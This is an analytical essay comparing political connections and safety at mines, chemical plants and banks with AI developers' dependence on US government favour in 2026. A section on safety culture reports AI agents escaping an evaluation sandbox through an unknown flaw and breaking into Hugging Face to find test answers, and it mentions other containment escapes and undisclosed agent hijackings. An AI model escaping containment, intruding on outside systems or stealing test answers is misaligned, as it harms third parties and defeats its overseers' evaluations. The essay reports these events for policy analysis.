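Politics may also have distorted the evidence. Yu and Dong gave their accounts to state media while in detention, and the central government had reason to prefer a story about corrupt local officials. The investigation team included two bodies that it criticised, the Ministry of Transport and the Tianjin government. Details such as the five unusual approvals are probably reliable, since they should have left written records, but nobody outside the government has been able to check the rest.

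Lu, Fu and Xue (2017), in *Research on behavioural causes of a fire and explosion accident*, concluded that Ruihai's organisation was the dominant cause of the accident and that outside causes had only a weak influence. Their model starts from workers' unsafe acts and moves outwards through the employer's habits and management, so it isn't surprising that regulators came out as less important. *Case study of the Tianjin accident* (2019) instead applies this kind of analysis to government institutions, to see how they fail to control risk. Calling the outside causes weak seems wrong, because Ruihai couldn't have mismanaged the warehouse if the authorities had refused to let it open.

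Ruihai would probably have counted as an unconnected firm in Fisman and Wang's data, even if it had been one of the listed chemical companies they studied. Neither owner is known to have been a mayor or vice-mayor, and Dong's shares were in someone else's name. If other firms hide their ties in the same way, statistical studies will count them as unconnected and understate the gap between connected and unconnected firms.

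### Influence over the rules

Massey and Ruihai both broke existing rules. Companies can also use political influence to change the rules, and most of the research on connections and accidents can't detect this. Shcherbakova, for example, studies only how MSHA enforced existing regulations. If an industry gets a rule weakened, every firm that has to follow the rule benefits, including those without political connections, so a comparison of connected and unconnected firms would show no difference, however much harm the change did.

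The US rule on chemical accidents, for example, has changed with politics. Since the 1990s the EPA has required plants that hold large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals to plan for accidents. After an explosion at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killed 15 people in 2013, the Obama administration set out to strengthen the rule. In January 2017 the EPA published a new version that required outside audits after accidents and closer coordination with local emergency services. Chemical and oil trade associations asked the Trump administration to reconsider it, and in June 2017 the EPA postponed it until February 2019.

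That August, Hurricane Harvey flooded the French company Arkema's plant in Crosby, Texas. The plant made organic peroxides, some of which catch fire if they get too warm. After the flood knocked out the power and the backup generators, workers moved the chemicals into refrigerated trailers, but these failed too and began to burn on 31 August. Nobody died, but more than 200 people had to leave their homes, and 21 sought medical help after breathing the fumes. Arkema had objected to parts of the new rule while the EPA was drafting it, so critics connected the fire with the delay.

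But the delay almost certainly didn't cause the fire. Even on the original timetable, the first of the main new requirements didn't take effect until March 2018. The rule's list of dangerous chemicals also leaves out the peroxides that burned, and the rule covered the plant only because of other chemicals there, such as sulphur dioxide. The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal body that investigates chemical accidents, concluded in 2018 that Arkema hadn't prepared for such a deep flood and that the industry had too little guidance on extreme weather. A broader rule might have made Arkema plan better, but that criticism applies as much to what the Obama administration left out as to what the Trump administration delayed.

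In August 2018 a federal appeals court struck down the delay. The EPA repealed most of the new accident-prevention requirements in 2019, and the Biden administration brought in a stronger version in 2024. In March 2025, under the second Trump administration, the EPA announced that it would reconsider that version. Plants had until May 2027 to comply with most of the 2024 requirements, but the EPA was already rewriting the rule in 2026.

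The industry sought influence openly, through petitions and comments that are public documents, but it is less clear how much difference these made. The rule became stricter under Democratic presidents and looser under Republican ones. That could reflect lobbying, but an administration that generally disliked regulation might have loosened the rule without being asked. Because the delay applied to the whole country, nobody can compare plants that had it with similar plants that didn't.

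A rule can also stay weak without any lobbying. Federal researchers applied in 1986 for a patent on a meter that could test on the spot whether coal dust was explosive. In 2010 MSHA inspectors were still mailing samples to a laboratory and waiting two to three weeks for results. McAteer and colleagues blamed the agencies for not pushing the meter into use and described no campaign against it. MSHA also waited until after Upper Big Branch to raise the required share of non-combustible material in the dust from 65 to 80 percent in most tunnels.

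### What cases can show

Investigators can uncover things that no statistical study would find, such as Yu's gifts and Dong's hidden shares. They can also show that a suspected mechanism was absent, as with the timetable of the chemical rule. But they study a company because it has had a disaster. If 40 percent of firms in a dangerous industry have political ties and the ties don't affect safety, about 40 percent of disasters will still happen at connected firms, and investigators will find the ties each time. To learn whether ties matter, we'd also need to know how common they are at firms that had no disaster, and investigators don't collect this.

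Peabody Energy, the largest US coal producer, also lobbied heavily in Washington. Six people died at its mines from 2000 to 2009, compared with 23 at Massey's, which produced less than a quarter as much coal. Better management doesn't explain the whole difference, because Peabody dug much of its coal from surface mines, which are safer. Still, anyone who looked only at Massey would conclude that politically powerful coal companies are deadly, and no inquiry has examined how Peabody avoided a disaster like Upper Big Branch.

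Hindsight also makes political influence harder to judge. After a mine explodes, a phone call to the governor's office or an inspector's new job with a coal company looks sinister, although such things presumably also happen around mines that never explode. Testimony can also be incomplete. Eighteen company officials, including Blankenship, refused to answer questions about Upper Big Branch, citing their right not to incriminate themselves. They were the people most likely to know whether Massey had asked a politician for help.

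Disasters also happen where political ties play no obvious part. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A presidential commission blamed a failed rubber seal and poor decisions by middle managers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later argued that the fault lay deeper in NASA's organisation. Engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights and, because nothing terrible followed, gradually came to treat the damage as normal.

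McAteer and colleagues used the normalization of deviance, an idea Vaughan developed in her study of the Challenger disaster, to explain Massey. Miners there had become used to working with too little air, and a manager suspended one foreman for three days after he stopped work to fix the ventilation. Such habits can form in a company without political connections. Political protection might still help them last, because a company that expects few consequences has less reason to change. The Challenger case doesn't show how much a strict regulator would have helped, since NASA was itself a government agency and largely policed its own safety.

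## How AI developers depend on government favour

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, need more from governments than lenient inspectors. In the United States, they now in practice need officials' consent to release their best models. They also want military contracts, sites and power for data centres, and protection from state laws. In 2026 the Trump administration used its power over several of these matters, often without publishing any rules. Developers, their leaders and their investors gave well over $100 million to political groups, though they didn't all back the same side.

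### Permission to release a model

The Trump administration had promised to leave AI developers alone. Its approach changed after April 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that its new model Mythos was unusually good at hacking, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats.

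President Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from technology executives and David Sacks, his former AI adviser (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Companies had argued that a longer review of new models would slow their releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

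The order Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), was narrower. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to select. Under section 3(c), none of this authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

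Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that a particular export needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter covered Mythos and Fable, a version of the same model with more safeguards for public use. Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either.

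Anthropic received the US government's letter at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It switched off both models for all customers that day, presumably because it could not quickly check every user's nationality.

The Center for American Progress calls this a stark contradiction of the June order. Legally it may not be one, because Section 3(c) limits only what that part of the order authorises, and the department relied on export powers it already had. But a developer that read the order and expected a voluntary system would have been badly wrong.

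The letter didn't explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government had given it only verbal evidence, so outsiders had little to check. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

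The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) report in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that the company agreed in return to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious use. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, and the department itself would judge whether it had broken them.

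Two White House offices asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government had approved. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI released the model to a small group on 26 June. About 20 partners were to get access, and chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported. The administration then cleared a wide release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the public got the model on 9 July.

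Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its limits as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) quotes Altman as writing that "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". The Center for American Progress thinks OpenAI agreed partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. This is plausible, since the request came about two weeks after the letter, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company would otherwise have refused.

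### Rules that nobody has published

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to make it public. In October, Adam Conner, who wrote the earlier Center for American Progress article, pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who had access to its terms, or whether developers that joined could still share models with foreign governments.

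Critics with quite different politics have called the result a licensing system in all but name. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, recounts that its writer predicted this when Trump signed the order and felt vindicated by the end of June. The Axios newsletter *AI+ Government* called it a "shadow AI policy" of separate interventions in particular companies.

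Vetting gives officials a lot of bargaining power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that if a developer can't earn anything from a model until officials clear it, an administration can extract concessions that have little to do with safety. The Center for American Progress imagines officials approving one company's model while holding back a rival's, or giving early access to one political party. Neither group says this has happened, but it would be hard to know because the framework is secret.

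Secrecy also makes these decisions harder to study. Economists could study mine owners' lobbying because MSHA publishes its citations and fines, but there is no public list of which companies submitted AI models, how long the government kept each model, or what it asked for in return.

### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government when the June letter arrived. It had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Thomas and colleagues reported that the Defense Department then designated the company a "supply-chain risk", which stops contractors from using Anthropic's AI in their military work. This penalty is bigger than the loss of one contract because Anthropic also loses sales to other companies.

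The government's fight with Anthropic began in February and was still in the federal courts in August, according to the Center for American Progress. One day after the government acted against Anthropic, OpenAI signed its own contract to provide AI on classified systems. Having a rival available so soon must have weakened Anthropic's position. If every leading developer had insisted on the same limits as Anthropic, the department would have had to accept them or do without the best models.

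We can't tell from this how much OpenAI gave up to get the contract. But the episode shows that a developer can lose government business by limiting how customers use its models, a risk that most safety precautions in a mine don't carry.

### State laws and data centres

Developers also want the federal government to override, or pre-empt, state AI laws so that they have one set of rules to follow. New York and California have passed laws on the most capable models. According to the law firm Lathrop GPM, Trump signed an executive order on pre-emption in December 2025. The Justice Department then joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

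A president can't cancel state laws by executive order, so the industry needs Congress or the courts to do so. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate had already removed a pre-emption provision from a bill. Around the beginning of June 2026, members of both parties circulated a new draft that would create a federal framework and temporarily pre-empt some state laws. This largely explains why the industry spent so much on the congressional elections that November.

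Data centres house the computers that train and run AI models. In a Gallup poll, 70 percent of Americans opposed building data centres in their area. Trump has backed rapid construction of the centres anyway, and on 29 September he said that technology executives had agreed to give more money to local schools or reduce energy costs. His support probably helps developers less with building data centres than with releasing models, because local and state officials decide many of the permits and answer to nearby residents.

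### The September accord

Trump made his remarks about data centres on the day he signed a safety agreement with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. The agreement was formally called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

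The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and create a board committee to read the auditors' reports. These commitments are voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding", and the text leaves open making them law later. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that he also praised the companies' "self-policing" and said earlier that day that he would never stifle the technology. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported the pact alongside support for data centre expansion.

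The companies gave up little by making these promises. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already doing some of these things or had committed to them before. The president's position on regulation wasn't new either. So the companies may not have traded their promises for a president who would help them build and wouldn't regulate them. Both sides may simply have liked announcing what they would have done anyway, at a time when the public was worried about AI.

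The accord had no dates at first. In early December the six companies reached an agreement with the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. They agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold the first meeting of the board committee by the same date. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the pledges are still voluntary, and the companies haven't agreed a deadline for the auditors to finish.

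Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing". The promises in the accord might still be more binding than they look, because a company that breaks them would be ignoring officials who can also hold up its next model. But this gives companies an incentive to satisfy the administration, which may not be the same as being safe.

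### Chinese developers

Chinese developers depend on the state even more directly. The James Madison Institute, which warns the US government against becoming similar, notes that the Chinese government can veto which AI products its citizens use and what those products say. Chinese developers also depend on the US government, which restricts exports of the advanced chips they need for training. They have fewer ways to push back against their own government, and can't pay for election campaigns against its AI policy, as Anthropic has done in the United States. In China, political ties such as former mayors in management or owners with seats in the People's Congress, which economists have counted at chemical and mining firms, may be a better guide to influence than campaign finance reports.

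### Political money

US AI developers' most visible political ties are donations, mostly to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The table lists the large donations that news reports have linked to particular people or companies in AI.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | What the recipient supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | Candidates who favour light, national AI rules |
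| Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their investment firm | Leading the Future | $50 million | As above |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc. | $25 million | President Trump |
| Andreessen and Horowitz | MAGA Inc. | $9 million | As above |
| Tools for Humanity, a company linked to Altman | MAGA Inc. | $5 million | As above |
| Elon Musk | MAGA Inc. | $5 million | As above |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | At least $40 million | States' right to make their own AI rules |
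| Dario Amodei | A super PAC for AI safeguards | $1 million | AI regulation |

The figures for Leading the Future and Public First Action come from a Reuters report relayed by the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網 in *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*. The MAGA Inc. figures come from Raw Story's *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026), which relays an investigation by The Lever. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported Amodei's gift in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*.

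Altogether, $75 million went to Leading the Future, $44 million to the president's super PAC and at least $41 million to groups that favour regulation. Andreessen and Horowitz don't run an AI developer, but their firm has invested in OpenAI.

The best-known total, from the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), is larger, at over $180 million in donations from developers, executives and investors before the 2026 midterm elections. The center, which campaigns for tighter limits on political money, describes the spending as a small group's effort to get the policies it wants. But it names Anthropic among the donors, so more than a fifth of the total is presumably Anthropic's $40 million, which funded the other side of the debate over state laws.

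The money available to the two sides is still very unequal. Leading the Future and its affiliates said by April that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). At the end of June, Leading the Future had $31.5 million left after giving $20 million to two affiliated groups, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It was trying to influence at least 48 races for Congress. Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026) reported that a former White House deputy chief of staff had also launched a $100 million campaign for Trump's AI agenda.

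Anthropic's first $20 million for Public First Action couldn't be used to influence federal elections, according to the newsletter *The Influence Machine*. Public First Action doesn't disclose all its donors, and at least $5.5 million that it passed to super PACs came from people it hasn't named.

### What the donors say the money means

OpenAI says the Brockmans gave to Leading the Future as private individuals and that no outside political group speaks for the company. Many of its staff apparently disagreed. Some criticised the gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, and in July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

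Greg Brockman had been expected to give a second $25 million in 2026, but he told staff in June that he had no plans to because the group had become "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). The Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for his decision.

Heitz and colleagues counted only gifts from companies' own political action committees. Their method would therefore exclude the Brockmans' personal gift to Leading the Future, even though it was 2,500 times the legal maximum for a donation from such a committee. Researchers using this method would record OpenAI as having no tie unless the company's own committee had also donated.

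Both sides say they want regulation. OpenAI has publicly called for binding national rules that depend on a model's capabilities. Leading the Future's spokesman told Reuters that the group supports politicians who will work on a strong national framework, but it opposes rules that would "overly restrict or delay" American AI. Charlie Blaettler of the Guardrails Alliance accused some industry leaders of publicly endorsing safety rules because the rules are popular, while paying to elect politicians who oppose them.

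Anthropic's motives are open to question too, since it may want rules that newcomers can't afford to follow, as large textile firms may have wanted with the cotton dust limits. This explanation doesn't fit very well, because Anthropic is paying to keep state laws that it would have to obey itself, possibly in dozens of versions. A company that only wanted to burden its rivals might prefer one strict federal law.

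### Ties that leave little record

Some of the most valuable ties probably don't appear in any financial disclosure. The reported calls before Trump postponed his order in May are an example, since an executive who phones the president doesn't necessarily have to register as a lobbyist. If the calls did change the order, they may have done more for developers than a year of ordinary lobbying.

Some people have also moved from industry into government, the reverse of the usual path. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force that oversees the September accord, was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. He may know the industry well enough to spot an empty promise, or he may be inclined to trust the industry. Economists' usual measures of political connections wouldn't count him.

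Ordinary lobbying still matters. *The Influence Machine* quotes Christopher Padilla, IBM's chief lobbyist, as saying his team had "simply outmaneuvered" the AI safety lobby, which had fewer ties in Washington. Lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their effectiveness, so this is weak evidence that IBM's work changed any policy.

### Whether the money has bought favours

The most specific accusation of government favour comes from an investigation by The Lever. In September 2024 the Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required AI companies to report regularly on their work. The Brockmans gave MAGA Inc. $25 million in September 2025, and the Trump administration formally withdrew the rule less than three months later. AI companies had also lobbied against the rule.

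The timing is suggestive, but the administration probably didn't need persuading. Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's AI order and did so, which made the reporting rule an obvious candidate for removal. The chemical accident rule raised the same problem. The gift also didn't exempt OpenAI from scrutiny, since nine months later the White House asked it to hold back GPT-5.6.

The contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic seems at first to support the idea that donations buy gentler treatment. OpenAI's president gave to Trump's super PAC, and the company received a military contract and a polite request. Anthropic funded opposition to pre-emption, and it was blacklisted and received an export order. In Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, one commentator suspected that officials weren't seriously worried about Fable and were using the law to hurt a company they disliked.

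But the two companies differed in other ways. Anthropic had refused the military's terms, which would have caused a dispute regardless of its donations. Fable was already on sale when officials became alarmed, so they had to recall it, whereas they could ask OpenAI to wait. The Center for American Progress, which distrusts the administration more than most, accepts that the administration's action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Trouble with officials could also lead to political spending, since it gives a company more reason to spend money on replacing them.

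## What the evidence predicts for safety culture at AI developers

Nobody seems to have compared the safety records of AI developers that have more government favour with those that have less, so any prediction about them has to come from studies of mines, factories and banks. Those studies measured deaths, fines and inspections, which are at best symptoms of safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats risk when nobody is checking. The predictions below are therefore inferences, and one could reasonably argue the opposite of each.

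### An accident to reason from

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking computers so that it could test how well they could hack. The models were in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the internet was an internal service that fetches software. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, because they inferred that it might store the answers to the test.

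Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. Mission Local (2026) reported that about 700 AI agents took part. Nobody was hurt, but the incident is the closest thing the industry has had to a well-documented industrial accident.

### Lighter consequences more than fewer checks

The best US evidence is on air pollution, where connected firms faced as many investigations as other firms but paid lower fines. If AI is similar, officials will test a favoured developer's models about as often as a rival's, but respond more gently to what they find. For example, they might privately ask the favoured developer for a short delay but issue a public order to a rival.

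This inference deserves only moderate confidence. The EPA carries out some inspections on a schedule, whereas federal officials have a lot of discretion over which AI models to examine. State attorneys general have similar discretion, and they probably investigated their donors less often.

Lower fines would hardly matter to the largest developers. SB 53, California's law on the most capable models, caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The Campaign Legal Center values OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, so the largest fine is about a millionth of either company's value. Holding back a new model would cost them much more. Political favour is therefore more likely to change a developer's behaviour if it affects when the developer can release models.

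Favoured companies can also learn the rules before others do. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read the unpublished federal framework for reviewing models, while open-source developers were largely left out. A company that knows what officials will test can fix those problems early, but it can also learn to pass the test without becoming much safer.

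### After a visible disaster

Politically connected Chinese firms apparently lost their protection from inspectors once workers had died. By analogy, a politically connected AI developer would probably lose its protection once one of its models did serious harm in public.

The strength of this inference depends on whether governments treat AI developers more like mines or more like banks. Officials had little reason to save a mine owner after an explosion, but in 2008 the US government gave more rescue money to politically connected banks than to others. A government that runs classified systems on a developer's models may find it hard to punish that developer, whatever the public thinks.

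The Hugging Face hack is a partial test. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, and *California Subpoenas OpenAI Over AI Cybersecurity Risks* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported the subpoena in October. Bonta then sued, blaming the hack on OpenAI's lack of safeguards, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026). But the best-known political gift from OpenAI's leaders went to President Trump's super PAC, and California's leaders are his opponents, so they had no favour to withdraw. A better test would be whether federal officials became stricter with OpenAI than they had been, but that is hard to judge because the federal framework is unpublished.

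If political protection fails only after visible harm, developers have a reason to hide harm. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers that had disclosed models escaping containment. Meta later disclosed incidents too, and Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident that the company hadn't disclosed, in which AI agents hijacked a German website. A developer that has reported no incidents may have avoided them through care or luck, or may have chosen not to disclose them.

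### Measured and unmeasured risks

When Chinese provinces began punishing officials for workplace deaths, connected firms may have shifted from skimping on safety to skimping on pollution control. AI developers might similarly work hardest on the risks that officials measure and neglect the rest. The federal order defines the models it covers by their hacking ability, so we would expect developers to take more care to prevent misuse by hackers than, for example, to check whether a model deceives the people testing it.

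A gap in SB 53 could have a similar effect. The law requires developers to report incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, as well as dangerous deception by a model outside an evaluation. It excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running when its models escaped, and a state official told legislators in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A developer that wanted fewer reportable incidents could do more of its risky work as evaluations, though there's no evidence that any developer has.

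The Chinese evidence for such a shift is weak, and AI safety measures may overlap more in the risks they reduce than gas checks and smoke filters do. For example, a sandbox that contains a model trying to hack its way out also contains one trying to deceive its testers. The predicted shift is more plausible for slow, expensive work that reduces only one kind of risk.

### Officials' careers

The "No safety, no promotion" laws suggest that officials' careers affect safety, as the audit model predicts. If this holds at AI developers, the same testing rules would give different results depending on whether testers suffer more for missing a danger or for delaying a product.

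The federal government's testers work at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its staff had begun answering informally to a White House office. This doesn't show that anyone has changed a test result. But if officials in that office care more about quick releases than about safety, a tester who finds a serious flaw now has more to lose by insisting on it.

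Requiring officials to approve models before release could give them a good reason to examine the models closely, because they would share the blame for any damage. But they would also have a reason to play down the damage afterwards, as Chinese officials seem to have done when their promotions depended on death counts.

Elected officials respond to incentives too. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. In November 2026 his administration recommended state-set safety standards, mandatory independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped testing environments. AI had become more dangerous since the veto,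 but inaction had also become politically riskier.

### Why favour might make developers safer

A government that wants safety can make it a condition of favourable treatment. Private Chinese firms whose owners held provincial or national political seats polluted less than others, apparently because the national government had made the environment a priority. US officials who control the release of a model could demand thorough tests, better security or continued monitoring in return for approving it. The Commerce Department did something like this when it lifted its controls on Anthropic's models in exchange for safety promises. The developers with the most to lose from displeasing officials might then become the most careful.

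This works only if officials can tell a safe model from one that just looks safe. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues against accepting high-stakes AI outputs on trust in institutions, without evidence that others can verify. The same argument applies to an official clearance without published test results.

The government is also a customer with secrets to protect. A defence agency that puts a model on a classified network will probably insist on protection against theft, strict access controls, and a record of what the model does. Some of these practices should carry over to the developer's other products. Coal mining has no equivalent, because a power station gains nothing if the mine that supplies it is well ventilated. But a defence agency mostly cares about its own secrets, and might not care whether the public version of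 the model could help someone build a weapon.

Public attention may also make developers more careful, since the leading ones attract far more of it than most mining companies do. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have also signed a letter calling for slower development. Skilled researchers can usually find another job, so managers may find them harder to ignore than Massey found its miners.

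It's less clear whether attention has changed what developers do. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates developers' safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. That assessment came out too close to the hack to show how the companies responded to it.

Of the three arguments, evidence from other industries best supports the one that officials can demand safety. But it also suggests that firms deliver what officials care about, and the federal order's definition of covered models mentions hacking but not the other risks.

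### Where the analogy breaks down

Politically connected mines could evade existing safety rules, but AI developers have few such rules to evade. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that nothing sets a substantive standard that a model must meet before release. Lenient enforcement therefore can't do much harm, and political influence probably matters more in deciding whether there will be rules at all. Comparing developers wouldn't reveal this influence, because they all benefit when a rule is missing.

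In early 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, and they said much less about enforcement. Most didn't think industry had captured US AI policy yet. The researchers didn't contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI, and the interviews took place well before officials began deciding which models could be released.

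In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched news articles about large AI events for signs of corporate capture. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, they found 27 established patterns and compared the companies' methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News articles are good evidence of what companies tried to do, but not of whether those efforts changed policy.

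*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), citing work by Thomas Metcalf, gives three reasons to expect capture in AI: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few firms have most of the resources. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that large technology firms have often exploited existing regulation instead of seeking new barriers to competition. It also points out that AI threatens the interests of teachers, lawyers and health-care providers, who might try to influence a central regulator themselves. These arguments concern who shapes the rules, not whether better-connected developers have more accidents.

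AI also has no death count, and the harm from the Hugging Face hack fell on another company. Miners have an obvious reason to report a gas leak, and an explosion costs the mine's owner a lot. A developer may bear only a small part of the damage its models do to outsiders, much as a bank's owners bear only part of its losses. We should therefore expect weak oversight to matter more for AI than for mines. The best US study of harm to outsiders supports this only to a limited extent, because it found no clear rise in pollution when regulators were lenient towards polluters.

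There are very few AI developers. Fisman and Wang could compare 129 connected firm-years with 1,346 unconnected ones, but every company that signed the September accord has access to the White House. Political favour among AI developers differs only in degree, and Anthropic's experience in June shows that it can change within weeks.

A government can also punish a developer for being cautious, as the Defense Department did when it blacklisted Anthropic over its limits on military use of its models. A developer that wants favour might therefore weaken its safeguards even if inspectors are strict and honest. The nearest precedent in the research is the period when Chinese provinces inspected the state coal mines and kept the taxes the mines paid, and so gained from unsafe production. The US government has no similar tax on AI models, but it wants the country's developers to stay ahead of China's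 and wants their models for its own use. As far as the studies show, the Chinese provinces didn't penalise mines for being too safe, so the evidence offers little guidance on how large this effect might be.

### What researchers could measure

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) provides the most direct measure of safety culture so far. It scored the published safety plans of 12 developers, and eight received 10 percent or less on risk culture. Anthropic and xAI each received 50 percent, although Anthropic funded the opposition to Trump's AI policy and xAI's owner gave to Trump's super PAC. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, and the scores reflect what developers write, which may differ from what they do.

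Still, researchers could score a developer's plan again whenever it changes, and compare each developer's scores before and after it wins a large contract or falls out with officials. This would be a comparison with firm fixed effects, but the release of a more capable model at about the same time could distort it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests looking beyond documents. Safety researchers describe a scale of organisational cultures, from "pathological" ones that deny problems and blame people, through "reactive" and "bureaucratic" ones, to "generative" ones that look for hidden faults before they cause an accident. An auditor could place a developer on this scale by checking, for example, what happened to the last ten employees who raised a concern.

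State laws on safety plans and incident reports should provide more data. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later rules.

| Source | Available from | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | Already | Promises, and when developers weaken them | Plans may not match practice |
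| California incident reports | January 2026 | Serious incidents, within 15 days | The public gets only anonymised summaries |
| Embedded outside assessors | Late 2026 | What staff do and how managers respond | Developers negotiate what the assessors can examine |
| New York incident reports | January 2027 | Serious incidents, within 72 hours | Developers decide what to report |
| Illinois audits | 2028 | An outside check on large developers every year | Few developers and no earlier audits for comparison |

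*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives the New York deadline, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) gives the Illinois date.

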